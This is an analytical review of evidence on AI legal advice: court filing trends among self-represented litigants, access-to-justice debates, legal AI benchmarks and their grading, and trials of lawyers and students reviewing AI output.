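Shah and Levy compared all self-represented cases before and after LLMs arrived, counting only those that ended within 180 days. Dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% of cases and settlements from 20% to 23%, while losses fell from 19% to 13%. Wins stayed below 1%. Since many more people were suing, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. This increase is probably the best evidence in the two studies that AI widens access to justice, although some settlements may be worth little and some of these plaintiffs might otherwise have hired a lawyer.

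It is also unclear how many of the extra cases AI caused. Excluding prisoners' petitions, self-represented litigants filed about 23,000 federal cases a year from 2005 to 2022 and 41,490 in fiscal year 2025. Their share of cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has shown that AI is driving litigation that wouldn't otherwise have reached court. Georgetown Law offers other explanations, including rising household debt and federal agencies' retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025. Shah and Levy found the increase mainly in simpler cases, such as consumer credit and foreclosure, where drafting is much of the work. But people in financial trouble are also likely to have such cases.

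Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that publishes legal AI benchmarks, compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. By 2025, self-representation in ordinary cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to the prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 after they allowed for an earlier upward trend. Prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots, so the comparison supports the AI explanation. Local changes that affected both groups equally can't explain the difference, but rising debt or weaker consumer protection could, because they mostly affect people outside prison. AI probably contributed to the increase, but nobody knows how much.

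### Who pays for the extra filings

A litigant can now draft a complaint for almost nothing, but a judge still has to read it and the defendant may have to pay a lawyer to answer it. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which are the filings, orders and other events that a court records in each case. By mid-2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before LLMs, because there were more cases and each had 38% more entries. Federal judges cannot save time by drafting opinions with AI, because current guidance bars them from doing so. The extra filings also cost opponents money. The insurer Nippon Life, which is suing OpenAI, says that a woman who had already settled her claim later made over 60 filings written by ChatGPT.

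Georgetown Law replies that calling the extra filings a burden blames people for using the one resource they can afford, and adds that companies use AI to sue people over debts in state courts. Cases in which lawyers represented the parties also had 23% more entries each, so self-represented litigants are not the only source of the extra paper. Courts exist to hear sound claims, even when there are more of them, so the extra filings are a burden without a benefit only where the claims are weak or the documents repetitive. Shah and Levy saw little change in how cases ended, which suggests that the average claim did not get much weaker. Cohen-Sasson found a higher dismissal rate for flagged complaints, which suggests that some claims did get weaker.

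So far, cases are taking no longer to finish. But neither study covers state and local courts, which handle over 90% of American litigation. *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025) cites an estimate of 100 million state court cases a year. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state and local courts because the rules are simpler, but they have not yet measured it.

### Software for the poor and lawyers for the rich

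The legal scholar Drew Simshaw warned in 2022 that AI could produce a two-tier system of legal services, in which rich clients keep their lawyers and poor ones have to make do with software. The gap could be wider than that, because the most specialised legal AI remains largely restricted to professionals, as Owens and colleagues note, and the public has to use general chatbots. The rich would then have both the lawyers and the better software. Rich clients are still paying for lawyers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the largest American law firms reported 13% more revenue in 2025 for almost the same number of billable hours.

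Two tiers of legal service already exist, which weakens the objection that AI would create them. People in the lower tier often get no help at all, so software that gives sound advice would narrow the gap even if lawyers remained better. A stronger objection is that governments could cut legal aid because chatbots exist, which would leave some poor clients with software instead of a lawyer. *Legal Ethics of AI Snake Oil* argues that demand for quick technical solutions is a sign of broken institutions that AI alone cannot fix.

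There is little evidence on who benefits. US federal courts let people who cannot afford the $405 filing fee apply to sue without paying it in advance. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with such a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. But the total number of cases filed by self-represented plaintiffs in an average quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, so cases with a waiver still rose by about 30%, from roughly 1,760 to 2,310. Cases without one rose by about 70%. Poorer people are therefore filing more, but filings have grown faster among people who can pay the fee.

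### Who answers for the advice

Another objection is that even accurate software lacks a lawyer's duty of loyalty to the client. It has no licence or reputation to lose if it betrays her, and no penalty would deter it. Owens and colleagues argue that an adviser normally bears responsibility for whether the advice is sound, whereas people who rely on a chatbot take on both the decision and the risk. OpenAI, for example, argues in its defence against Nippon Life that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to help someone abuse the courts.

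But a company that runs the software can owe duties to the client, hold a licence and carry insurance. Clients already rely on law firms, which are also organisations, without being able to see whether the people in them are loyal. This objection is much stronger against AI alone than against a regulated AI firm, provided that clients have a real remedy when the firm's advice is careless or disloyal.

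*Trust Me*, an essay on legal ethics, defends human lawyers on grounds that no company can answer by accepting liability. It accepts that AI will soon surpass lawyers in legal knowledge, but argues that lawyers can still share the moral weight of a hard decision by feeling responsible for what they help a client do. The dismissed worker might well want that from whoever tells her to refuse £22,000. But the essay concedes that human lawyers will be worth less to clients who want only expertise. People who cannot afford a lawyer do not have this moral support now, so they would not lose it by using software.

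Other writers object to treating legal judgement as prediction. As Owens and colleagues summarise them, Mireille Hildebrandt (2015) argues that legal reasoning depends on people being able to interpret and contest legal texts, which fits badly with systems built to predict, and Frank Pasquale (2020) argues that legal judgement draws on expertise in contexts and relationships that is hard to automate. The legal scholar Dana Remus and the economist Frank Levy warned in 2017 that reducing legal advice to prediction could hold back the law's development. If every adviser told clients only what judges usually do, few people would bring the unusual claims that change the law.

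Part of Pasquale's argument depends on what machines can do, so tests could undermine it. Hildebrandt's argument would still apply to a system whose advice was indistinguishable from a good lawyer's, but it is more persuasive about judges than about advisers. A judge's decision binds people who never agreed to it, so they have a strong claim to an explanation from someone accountable for it. A client can reject advice, and if she sues, a human judge still hears both sides. Some legal work, such as a letter demanding unpaid wages, also needs very little interpretation.

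### What evidence could settle

If tests showed that an AI system advised dismissed workers as well as a good lawyer does, and its provider paid for its mistakes, the objection about errors would fail and the two-tier objection would be much weaker. Most of the extra court cases would be sound, so paying for them would be a matter of public budgets. But the arguments in *Trust Me* and in Hildebrandt's work would still apply, because they concern what people owe one another when they use the law.

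The access-to-justice argument also depends on evidence. It rests on the principle that people should be able to use their legal rights, and on the assumption that AI advice is better than none. Neither court study tests this assumption, because court records leave out everyone who asked a chatbot and then settled, gave up a bad claim or abandoned a good one. Researchers could test it directly by offering an AI adviser to a randomly chosen half of a group of people with legal problems, then following everyone in the group, whether or not they went to court.

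Without such a test, people who put access first and people who put accuracy first can both cite the federal figures. Better data would narrow their disagreement but not end it, because they also disagree about how much risk an uninformed client should be free to take. A client who can afford a human lawyer can judge for herself whether she wants one to share responsibility for her decision.

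## Choosing which legal tasks to hand over

A client can give AI part of a legal problem and keep the rest for a lawyer or herself. The Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* is compiling a list of the tasks involved in an eviction, a divorce or a debt claim, from making sense of the problem to reviewing a settlement. AI may do some of these tasks well and others badly, and four questions help a client tell which.

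### Four questions about a task

Whether to hand over a legal task depends partly on whether someone can check the answer with less work than it takes to produce it. The decorator with the unpaid £7,000 bill can compare a draft letter with her invoice in two minutes. But if checking an answer means repeating the research, using AI saves very little.

Whether to hand over a task depends partly on whether an error can be undone. A client can send a second letter if the first asks for the wrong amount, but she will usually lose her claim if she misses the limitation deadline, the last date on which the law lets her bring it.

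Whether to hand over a task depends partly on whether the answer could rest on facts the client does not know to mention. She can't list those facts, but she can often tell how likely it is that such facts exist. A letter about an invoice depends mostly on the invoice. A will depends on her family, her property and her past, and she may not realise that a jointly owned house or an earlier marriage matters.

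Whether a check is worth paying for depends on how much is at stake. The dismissed worker has an offer of £22,000, which her employer will probably withdraw if she misses her deadline. If a lawyer charges £100 to confirm the date and always gets it right, paying him is worthwhile whenever the chance that the AI's date is too late exceeds 100/22,000, or about one in 220. A mistake in the decorator's letter might cost the decorator £20 worth of her time, so a £100 check would be a waste even if every draft contained a mistake.

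| Task | Cheaper to check than produce? | Can an error be undone? | Facts the client may leave out | At stake | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter demanding an unpaid invoice | Yes, against the invoice | Usually, with a second letter | Few, unless the customer disputes the work | The invoice | AI alone |
| Limitation deadline | Yes, for a lawyer | Rarely | Some, such as the event that started the clock | The whole claim | AI, with a lawyer confirming the date |
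| Simple will | Only partly, since the checker must ask about the family again | Easily before death, with difficulty after | Many, such as a stepchild or a jointly owned home | The estate | Lawyer with AI |
| Whether a settled claim can be reopened | No, the checker must repeat the work | Only before the client acts on it | Many, such as what she was told before signing | The settlement and further legal costs | Lawyer |

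A client who can afford only half an hour of a lawyer's time should spend it checking the deadline and use AI to write the letter. Filing weeks early also reduces the risk from a wrong date. A will is harder to get right than it sounds. In the IFF study, wills failed even for people with simple circumstances.

Of the four tasks, the question about the settled claim is the easiest to misjudge, because a chatbot can answer it in one confident sentence. A reliable answer depends on the wording of the agreement and how the client came to sign it. Someone who is wrongly told "yes" may start a long and expensive legal fight, as the woman in the Nippon Life case allegedly did.

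### How often AI finishes the job

On Harvey's benchmark, a model reads a set of documents and produces a piece of legal work, such as a report on the contracts of a company that a client wants to buy. These are tasks that a lawyer would give a junior colleague. Each task has a list of criteria, and a model passes only if it meets all of them. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports a November run of 44 models on the benchmark's 120 unpublished tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first, passing 27% of the tasks, although it met 96% of the individual criteria.

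These two figures are compatible because a small chance of failure on each criterion becomes a large chance of failing at least one. If a task had 35 criteria and a model had a 96.3% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all 35 only 27% of the time. Whether this matters to a client depends on which criterion the model missed. A report that leaves out a minor contract may still be useful, but not if the missing contract could stop the deal. Vals gives no score for lawyers on the same tasks.

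The top scores on Harvey's benchmark have risen quickly and models have probably improved, but the scores can't show by how much. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that the best model passed 7.1% of tasks in May 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports a best score of 14.2% in July on a separate version of the benchmark, where 13 of 28 models passed no tasks. The May, July and November results come from different software and different graders. Before the November run, Harvey also removed 17 criteria that no model could have met. A model must meet every criterion to pass a task, so up to 17 of the 120 tasks may have been impossible to pass until then. The July leader was Claude Fable 5, and a newer version of it scored 5% in November.

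Harvey also has an interest in the results, because it builds legal AI agents and Vals lists it as a partner in the evaluation. Grupen and his co-authors, writing for Harvey, found that a different model led in each of three groups of practice areas and concluded that the best products will combine several models. That may be right, but the conclusion also favors Harvey's business, which sells software built on other developers' models.

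In the November results, Muse Ember passed 25% of the tasks, at an average of $0.12 and six minutes per task. The draft costs almost nothing, so nearly all the cost of delegating is the time a lawyer needs to find its errors.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) also tested complete tasks and found a similar result with different material. Corporate lawyers acted out client projects for several days, then wrote tasks based on the files they had produced. The best model on the 160 legal tasks, Gemini 3 Flash, met all the criteria 25.9% of the time. To confirm that people could do the tasks, experts who had not written them tried a fifth of the whole benchmark, which also covers banking and consulting. They found minor problems in 10% of the tasks they tried, but the paper does not report how often their answers would have passed. The lawyers also tried out tasks on leading models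 while writing them, which probably made the tasks harder than ordinary work. Mercor, which published the test, supplies AI developers with experts to help train their models.

Vidgen and colleagues ran every task eight times. Across all three professions, Gemini 3 Flash passed 24.0% of tasks on an average run, 36.7% at least once in eight runs and 13.4% in all eight. A client who asks the same question again may therefore get a better or worse answer, and she cannot tell which.

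Scores also depend heavily on what the test requires. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 67.0% on an earlier Mercor test of work from four professions, including associates at large law firms. On *APEX-Agents*, where it had to find the relevant material among dozens of files, the same model passed 18.3% of tasks and scored 32.9% with partial credit.

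Of the tests closest to what clients ask, *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) has the hardest questions. Lawyers wrote its 500 legal questions based on their own work and on what clients ask them, and 47% are from the position of a non-expert. Each answer gains points for what it should contain and loses points for errors. The best AI score was 0.50 out of 1, and 0.37 on the hardest half of the questions. A score of 0.50 means that the average answer earned about half of the available points, not that half the answers were right. A client could therefore get a sound answer that lacks detail or a detailed one with a serious mistake. The models date from 2025, there is no lawyers' score to compare them with, and the publisher, Scale AI, sells training data to AI developers.

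### Answering questions of law

AI does much better when someone has already turned the problem into a clear legal question. Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of October 2025 used 200 research questions and model answers supplied by large US law firms. It compared ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with lawyers who used no generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

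This is the best evidence that AI alone can match lawyers on a legal task, but the lead is less impressive than it looks. Vals suggests the lawyers lost points because their answers were shorter and left out things the model answers contained. The lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products. Vals also states that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. Those figures would imply an overall lead of about 21 points, not 5 to 9, so at least one of them must measure something else.

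The choice of products is another weakness. Vals let companies withdraw before publication, and it has a customer relationship with at least one that stayed. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing. At least one major company took part but kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If companies with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will be too high to represent the market as a whole.

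The missing products matter because their error rates are the best known. According to *Legal AI statistics*, a page published by the legal AI vendor Vaquill, a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated, or made false or unsupported statements, 17% to 33% of the time. These tools already used retrieval. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues found that general models did worse on cases from less prominent courts, where most people's disputes end up.

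The LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools were not part of the later Vals study, so it does not show whether they have improved. The specialised products it tested were no more accurate than ChatGPT, at about 80% each, though their sources scored six points higher. An answer can lose points for being incomplete, so 80% accuracy does not mean a 20% hallucination rate.

Older tests show uneven results across tasks. In the first Vals study, lawyers scored 70.1% at finding information in EDGAR, the database of American company filings, while the only AI product that attempted the task scored 55.2% (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, Hemrajani (2025) had advanced law students compare five 2024 models with a lawyer one year into practice. The students rated all five models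 above the lawyer for summarising a consumer complaint, but found that the models often invented material when doing research.

### Facts that nobody asked for

The lawyers who wrote the Vals questions had already decided what mattered, and they told the AI which jurisdiction's law to search. The dismissed worker has to describe her own case and may leave out the fact that decides it.

*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 undergraduates, half of them law students. Each student read about a real Chinese civil case for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as the claimant. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered essential. The other students included 68.1%, although their messages were almost as long. The sample is tiny, and someone describing her own dismissal would remember more than someone who had just read about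 it, but she could still leave out facts because she didn't know they mattered.

A good lawyer would ask for any essential facts that were missing. When such facts were missing in a second *LexPilot* experiment, the three models alerted the user to the gap less than 8% of the time, and in over a third of cases they simply predicted the result. The main experiment then measured how much less accurate predictions are without the key facts. It used 432 court judgments, each rewritten as one conversation with all the key facts and one without them. Models predicted whether the court had accepted each claim, in whole or in part. In the table below, 1 means perfect agreement with the court and 0 means no better than chance.

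| Model | Facts missing | After asking questions | All facts given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |

Asking up to three rounds of questions recovered 40% of what Claude Opus 5 had lost and 26% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The client was another AI model instructed to be helpful, so real clients might give less information. In a separate comparison, questions about the wrong facts lowered Claude Opus 5's score to 0.386, below its score with no questions. One likely reason is that a longer conversation seems more complete than it is.

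The quality of AI legal help also depends on how the client behaves. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models by having them interview simulated clients in 461 Chinese and American cases and then write a memo. GPT-5.5, which did best, asked roughly 58% of the questions that legal experts thought necessary, and its memos scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. Models did worst with clients who deferred to them or volunteered little, although such people probably most need an adviser to take the lead. Argumentative clients lowered performance much less. Several of the paper's contributors work for Alibaba, whose models were tested but didn't come first.

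One *DLawBench* case resembles the dismissed worker's. A client believed that her employer owed her performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts, and the interview supported every statement in its memo, but it scored zero on the legal issues. It had accepted the client's view that this was a case of underpaid wages and never tested whether she had a right to the performance pay. A client who read that memo would see her own account repeated accurately and find nothing wrong.

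Some graders now penalize this kind of error severely. *PLawBench* (2026), for example, gives a model no points for honesty if it asserts facts that it does not have enough information to know.

Other parts of a lawyer's work barely appear in these tests. Both *LexPilot* and *DLawBench* use cases that courts decided, so neither can show whether an AI would have been right to advise a client to settle. That depends on how much the employer fears a hearing and how the local tribunal usually treats such claims, and it may change with the employer's next letter. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* similarly criticises the Vals research study for consisting mostly of direct questions with a single answer and allowing no follow-up. Before building their tasks, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 professionals, 92 of them lawyers, and found that core work took up only 47% of their time.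 Meetings, messages and administration filled much of the rest, and lawyers learn what a client wants through some of these activities.

### Who marks the answers

Experts often disagree about whether an answer is good. Akyürek and colleagues had pairs of experts mark the same AI answers to 101 legal and financial questions, criterion by criterion. The experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.589, where 0 means two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. If each expert had marked half of the criteria as met, they would have disagreed on about 21% of them.

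Test designers handle disagreement between graders in different ways. In its research study, Vals averaged the scores of two or more people and sent every zero to another grader. Averaging is fair to the products but conceals the disagreement. An answer that one lawyer calls right and another calls wrong gets half marks, although it will be either right or wrong for a client who relies on it. A more common solution is to break each answer into narrow statements that are either true or false. Graders should agree almost perfectly on whether an answer "gives 14 March as the deadline", but they will agree less on whether it "gives sensible advice on settling". Narrow criteria therefore make grading more reliable, but they also favour the parts of legal work that a client would find easiest to check.

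Most of these tests use another AI model as the grader, because people are slow and expensive. *APEX-Agents* alone required about 125,000 separate grades. The evidence for model graders is better than one might expect:

| Test | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *PRBench* | Two experts | Kappa 0.589 |
| *PRBench* | Three model graders, each with the experts | Kappa 0.535 to 0.605 |
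| *DLawBench* | Panel of models with experts | Kappa 0.848 |
| *LexPilot* | One model with experts | 92.7% of grades |
| *APEX-Agents* | One model with experts | 98.5% of grades |

On *PRBench*, the best model graders agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. That makes them acceptable substitutes for one more expert, but their grades may still be wrong. If the experts and the models both miss a stronger legal claim, their grades will agree even though the client has bad advice.

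A model might also favour its own answers or those of related models. Gemini 3 Flash was the grader for *APEX-Agents* and also came first. Vidgen and colleagues checked for favouritism and found one undeserved pass among 84 criteria on which it had graded its own answers. That rate was similar to the rate for other models, but the sample was small. The *DLawBench* panel avoided the problem by excluding graders made by the same company as the model being tested. Vals graded Harvey's tasks with one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, so favouritism can't explain why a Google model came first.

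A grader's mistakes matter more when a model must meet every criterion to pass. If a grader wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, a perfect answer to a task with 35 criteria would pass only 70% of the time. Real mistakes may be rarer on very good answers, since Mercor's grader passed all 480 reference answers written by experts. Still, the leading model failed 73% of Harvey's tasks, and some of those failures may be grading mistakes.

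Giving lawyers the same tasks and graders as the AI would largely solve this, because strict or careless grading would then lower the lawyers' scores as well as the AI's. The two Vals studies and Hemrajani's study did this, but the 2026 tests of longer work did not.

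## Dividing the work between lawyer and AI

A lawyer with an AI system may do better or worse work than either would do alone. If the dismissed worker hires a lawyer who uses AI, she needs to know whether he does better work with the software than without it, and whether his advice is better than what she could have got from the software herself for almost nothing.

### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy is a stricter standard that requires the pair to do better than either the person or the AI alone. If a lawyer scores 60 on a task, the AI scores 70 and the lawyer with AI scores 66, there is augmentation but no synergy. The client would have had a better answer from the AI alone.

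Experiments usually find augmentation without synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people doing many kinds of work with generative AI. They measured each effect by Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. If lawyers' memo scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

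Across 1,955 effect sizes, people with AI did better than people alone by a Hedges' g of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. Only 54 experiments, with 171 effect sizes, also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by a g of 0.35. A 2024 review by the same researchers found a similar pattern, though most of the systems it covered were older and not generative.

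These averages are a weak guide to any one legal task, because results varied greatly between experiments and g treats gains in speed, accuracy and creativity as equivalent. Reported gains from AI were also larger in smaller experiments, so the augmentation figure may be too high. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

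The synergy figure may also slightly understate how well a person and an AI perform together. If the two are equally good alone, the pair is compared with whichever happened to score higher in the experiment. With 50 results per group, this luck would account for at most about 0.08 of the 0.35 shortfall.

People gained most from AI on tasks where the AI alone was better than they were. Results were also better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task, compared both with the person alone (augmentation) and with whichever of the two did better alone (synergy). Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding about dividing the work as something to test in further experiments, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. They also tested many such links without correcting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance.

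A client may sensibly hire a lawyer who uses AI even if there is no synergy between the two. Suppose the lawyer scores 70 and the AI 60 on half of the client's questions, the scores are reversed on the other half, and the lawyer with AI scores 67 on every question. Choosing the better of the two for each question would give the client 70, but she cannot tell which one that is. If she relied on the lawyer alone or the AI alone for all her questions, she would average 65, which is less than the 67 she gets from the lawyer with AI.

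### When review makes the answers worse

In the most common arrangement, the AI answers first and the lawyer reviews. Whether this improves the AI's answers depends on three rates: the AI's error rate (e), the share of its errors that the lawyer catches and corrects (d), and the share of its correct answers that he wrongly changes (f). The error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors the lawyer misses, and the second is the errors he introduces. The table shows the results when a lawyer reviews 1,000 answers, catching 60% of the errors and making 2% of the correct answers wrong.

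| | AI wrong 8% of the time | AI wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 80 | 20 |
| Errors the lawyer misses | 32 | 8 |
| Correct answers he spoils | 18 | 20 |
| Wrong after review | 50 | 28 |

A lawyer who corrects 60% of the AI's mistakes but spoils 2% of its correct answers cuts an 8% error rate to about 5% but raises a 2% error rate to about 2.8%. If d is the share of mistakes he corrects and f is the share of correct answers he spoils, he breaks even when the AI's error rate is f/(f + d), which is about 3.2% here. As the AI improves, he has to be more careful about what he changes. To improve on an AI with a 2% error rate while still correcting 60% of its mistakes, he must spoil fewer than about 1.2% of its correct answers.

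The severity of errors matters as well as their number. If a lawyer reviewing the AI's advice wrongly changes a filing deadline to a week earlier, the client has to hurry, but if the lawyer fails to notice that the AI's deadline is a week too late, the client may lose the claim. Review can therefore be worthwhile below the break-even rate if the errors it introduces are mostly harmless. It may also be worth paying for because the lawyer is accountable for the advice, a benefit the formula leaves out.

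### The first trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. Law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, a model from 2023, and the graders did not know who had used it. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained most.

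A related study, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2025), found that GPT-4 alone, given the best prompts, outperformed both the average student and the average student using AI. With basic prompts, it performed only as well as a mediocre student. The students using AI may therefore have fallen short of GPT-4 alone partly because of how they prompted it, and better training might have narrowed the gap.

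The form of help also matters. In a study of 206 law students, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave some students AI-written summaries of legal complaints and others the complaints with passages highlighted by AI. Highlighting cut the time students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries made no difference to speed or quality. This may be because careful readers have to check a summary against the complaint, while highlighted passages are already part of it.

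Newer tools improved quality more clearly. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a legal research product that uses retrieval. In the study, 127 students each did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI (Law Quadrangle, 2025). Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks.

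A client would notice clearer writing more easily than better legal analysis. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which was based on an earlier draft, reported that the gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, although o1-preview deepened the legal analysis on three tasks. Neither tool improved work on the one transactional task, a non-disclosure agreement. The draft reported 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview and three in the work done with Vincent AI.

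OpenAI and vLex, the company behind Vincent AI, gave the students free access to their tools but did not fund the trial. Schwarcz and his colleagues compared students who used AI with students who did not. Their results are evidence that AI helped the students, but they cannot show whether the students improved on the AI's own answers.

### Whether using AI weakens a lawyer's reasoning

A lawyer who lets AI read the cases may understand them less well, and then advise badly in a meeting or hearing where he has to think for himself. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz tested this at Minnesota in autumn 2025 with about 100 second- and third-year law students, and expected AI to do harm.

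Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four stages of the study. The students first had up to 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar area of property law and summarise the rule in a memo. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions to check its output against the sources. All the students then answered six multiple-choice questions without notes or AI, and spent up to an hour writing a second memo that applied the law to a new client's facts, again without AI. In the last 20 minutes, everyone revised the second memo with Gemini.

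Students who used AI for the first memo improved its quality by 50% to 70% and finished sooner, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. Their understanding seemed no worse than that of students who didn't use AI. The Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reported that the two groups averaged 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers out of six. The students who had used AI then did better at applying the law, even though they no longer had AI to help them.

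In the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explained that this advantage disappears after controlling for the quality of the first memo. He concluded that AI gave the students a better understanding of the rules, which they carried into the next task. But the students could still read their first memos while applying the law, so those who had used AI may simply have had better notes. That would also explain why they did no better on the closed-book questions. Whether AI improves a lawyer's understanding or only his notes hardly matters when he is at his desk, but it matters in a hearing, where he may have to answer a judge's question without his notes.

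Time pressure may also have affected the result. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a reader objected that students without AI could not absorb the material in 75 minutes. One of the researchers replied that the sources were 12 pages long, that earlier testing had shown the time to be adequate, and that those students used an average of 69.46 minutes. But an average so close to the limit suggests that many of them ran short of time, so AI might help less when a lawyer is not working to a tight deadline.

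In the revision stage, weak memos gained nearly two points, while strong ones lost as many as eight. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with little time accepted changes that made their writing less precise, but he says he can't be sure.

Some of this pattern would probably have appeared without AI. If grading involves luck, some of the highest first scores were lucky and would tend to fall on a second grading, while the lowest would tend to rise. The trial had no third group revising without AI, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to luck. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI can help with a first reading of the law, but weaker evidence that AI revision damages good work.

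The trial lasted about three hours, so it cannot show how years of AI use affect a lawyer. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that AI disrupts three ways lawyers become experts: constructing a draft, following connections during research, and learning how confident to be when the answer is uncertain. Schwarcz shares the concern and is wary of first-year students using AI too early, but neither has long-term data.

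If they are right, clients will eventually get worse reviewers. Suppose the next generation of lawyers catches 40% of AI errors instead of 60%, and still makes 2% of correct answers wrong. Review would then reduce an 8% error rate to 6.6% rather than 5%, and would add more errors than it removed whenever the AI's error rate was below 4.8%. AI may become accurate enough for this not to matter, but law firms would need to keep testing their reviewers to find out.

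### Reviewing debt claims in Los Angeles

The best evidence on AI-first review comes from a court task. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a ruling without a contested hearing. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over debts respond, so the court's staff have to find any defects in the claims. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

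Courts miss many errors when they grant default judgments. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which companies that buy unpaid debts had won such judgments. Three trained law students assessed each case and decided by majority. They found that the court should have refused judgment altogether in 4% of the cases, for example because the claim was too old, and should have reduced the amount in 10%. In 32%, they found that the company should have corrected its paperwork first.

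The court receives up to 30,000 such requests a year, so 4% would be about 1,200 people with judgments against them that should not have been granted. Because the sample contained so few serious defects, the true share could plausibly be from about 2% to 8%, or roughly 600 to 2,400 people a year.

The researchers then built an assistant with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and quotes the supporting passages from the court file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time per requirement.

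The researchers also measured the assistant's accuracy without a reviewer, so the trial can test for synergy.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
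| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with AI did better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but their average lead across all seven was only about one percentage point and was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that students do better with AI than without it, but only weak evidence that students with AI do better than AI alone.

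Worledge and colleagues found that students corrected most of the AI's mistakes, but also found some over-reliance, where students with the assistant accepted a wrong recommendation on a case that students without it had judged correctly. If the students caught 60% of the AI's errors, the average results imply that they also changed about 3.6% of its correct recommendations. At those rates, their review would add more errors than it removed once the AI's error rate fell below about 6%.

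Average accuracy is a misleading measure here, because most claims met most of the requirements. A reviewer who approved everything unread would have been right about 94% of the time, the same as the students with AI, but would have found no defects. The published rates imply that students alone found 67 of the 89 defects in the cases they reviewed and students with AI found 75. False alarms fell from about 144 without AI to about 76 with it. The assistant therefore helped mainly by stopping students from rejecting valid claims, although it also helped them protect some debtors.

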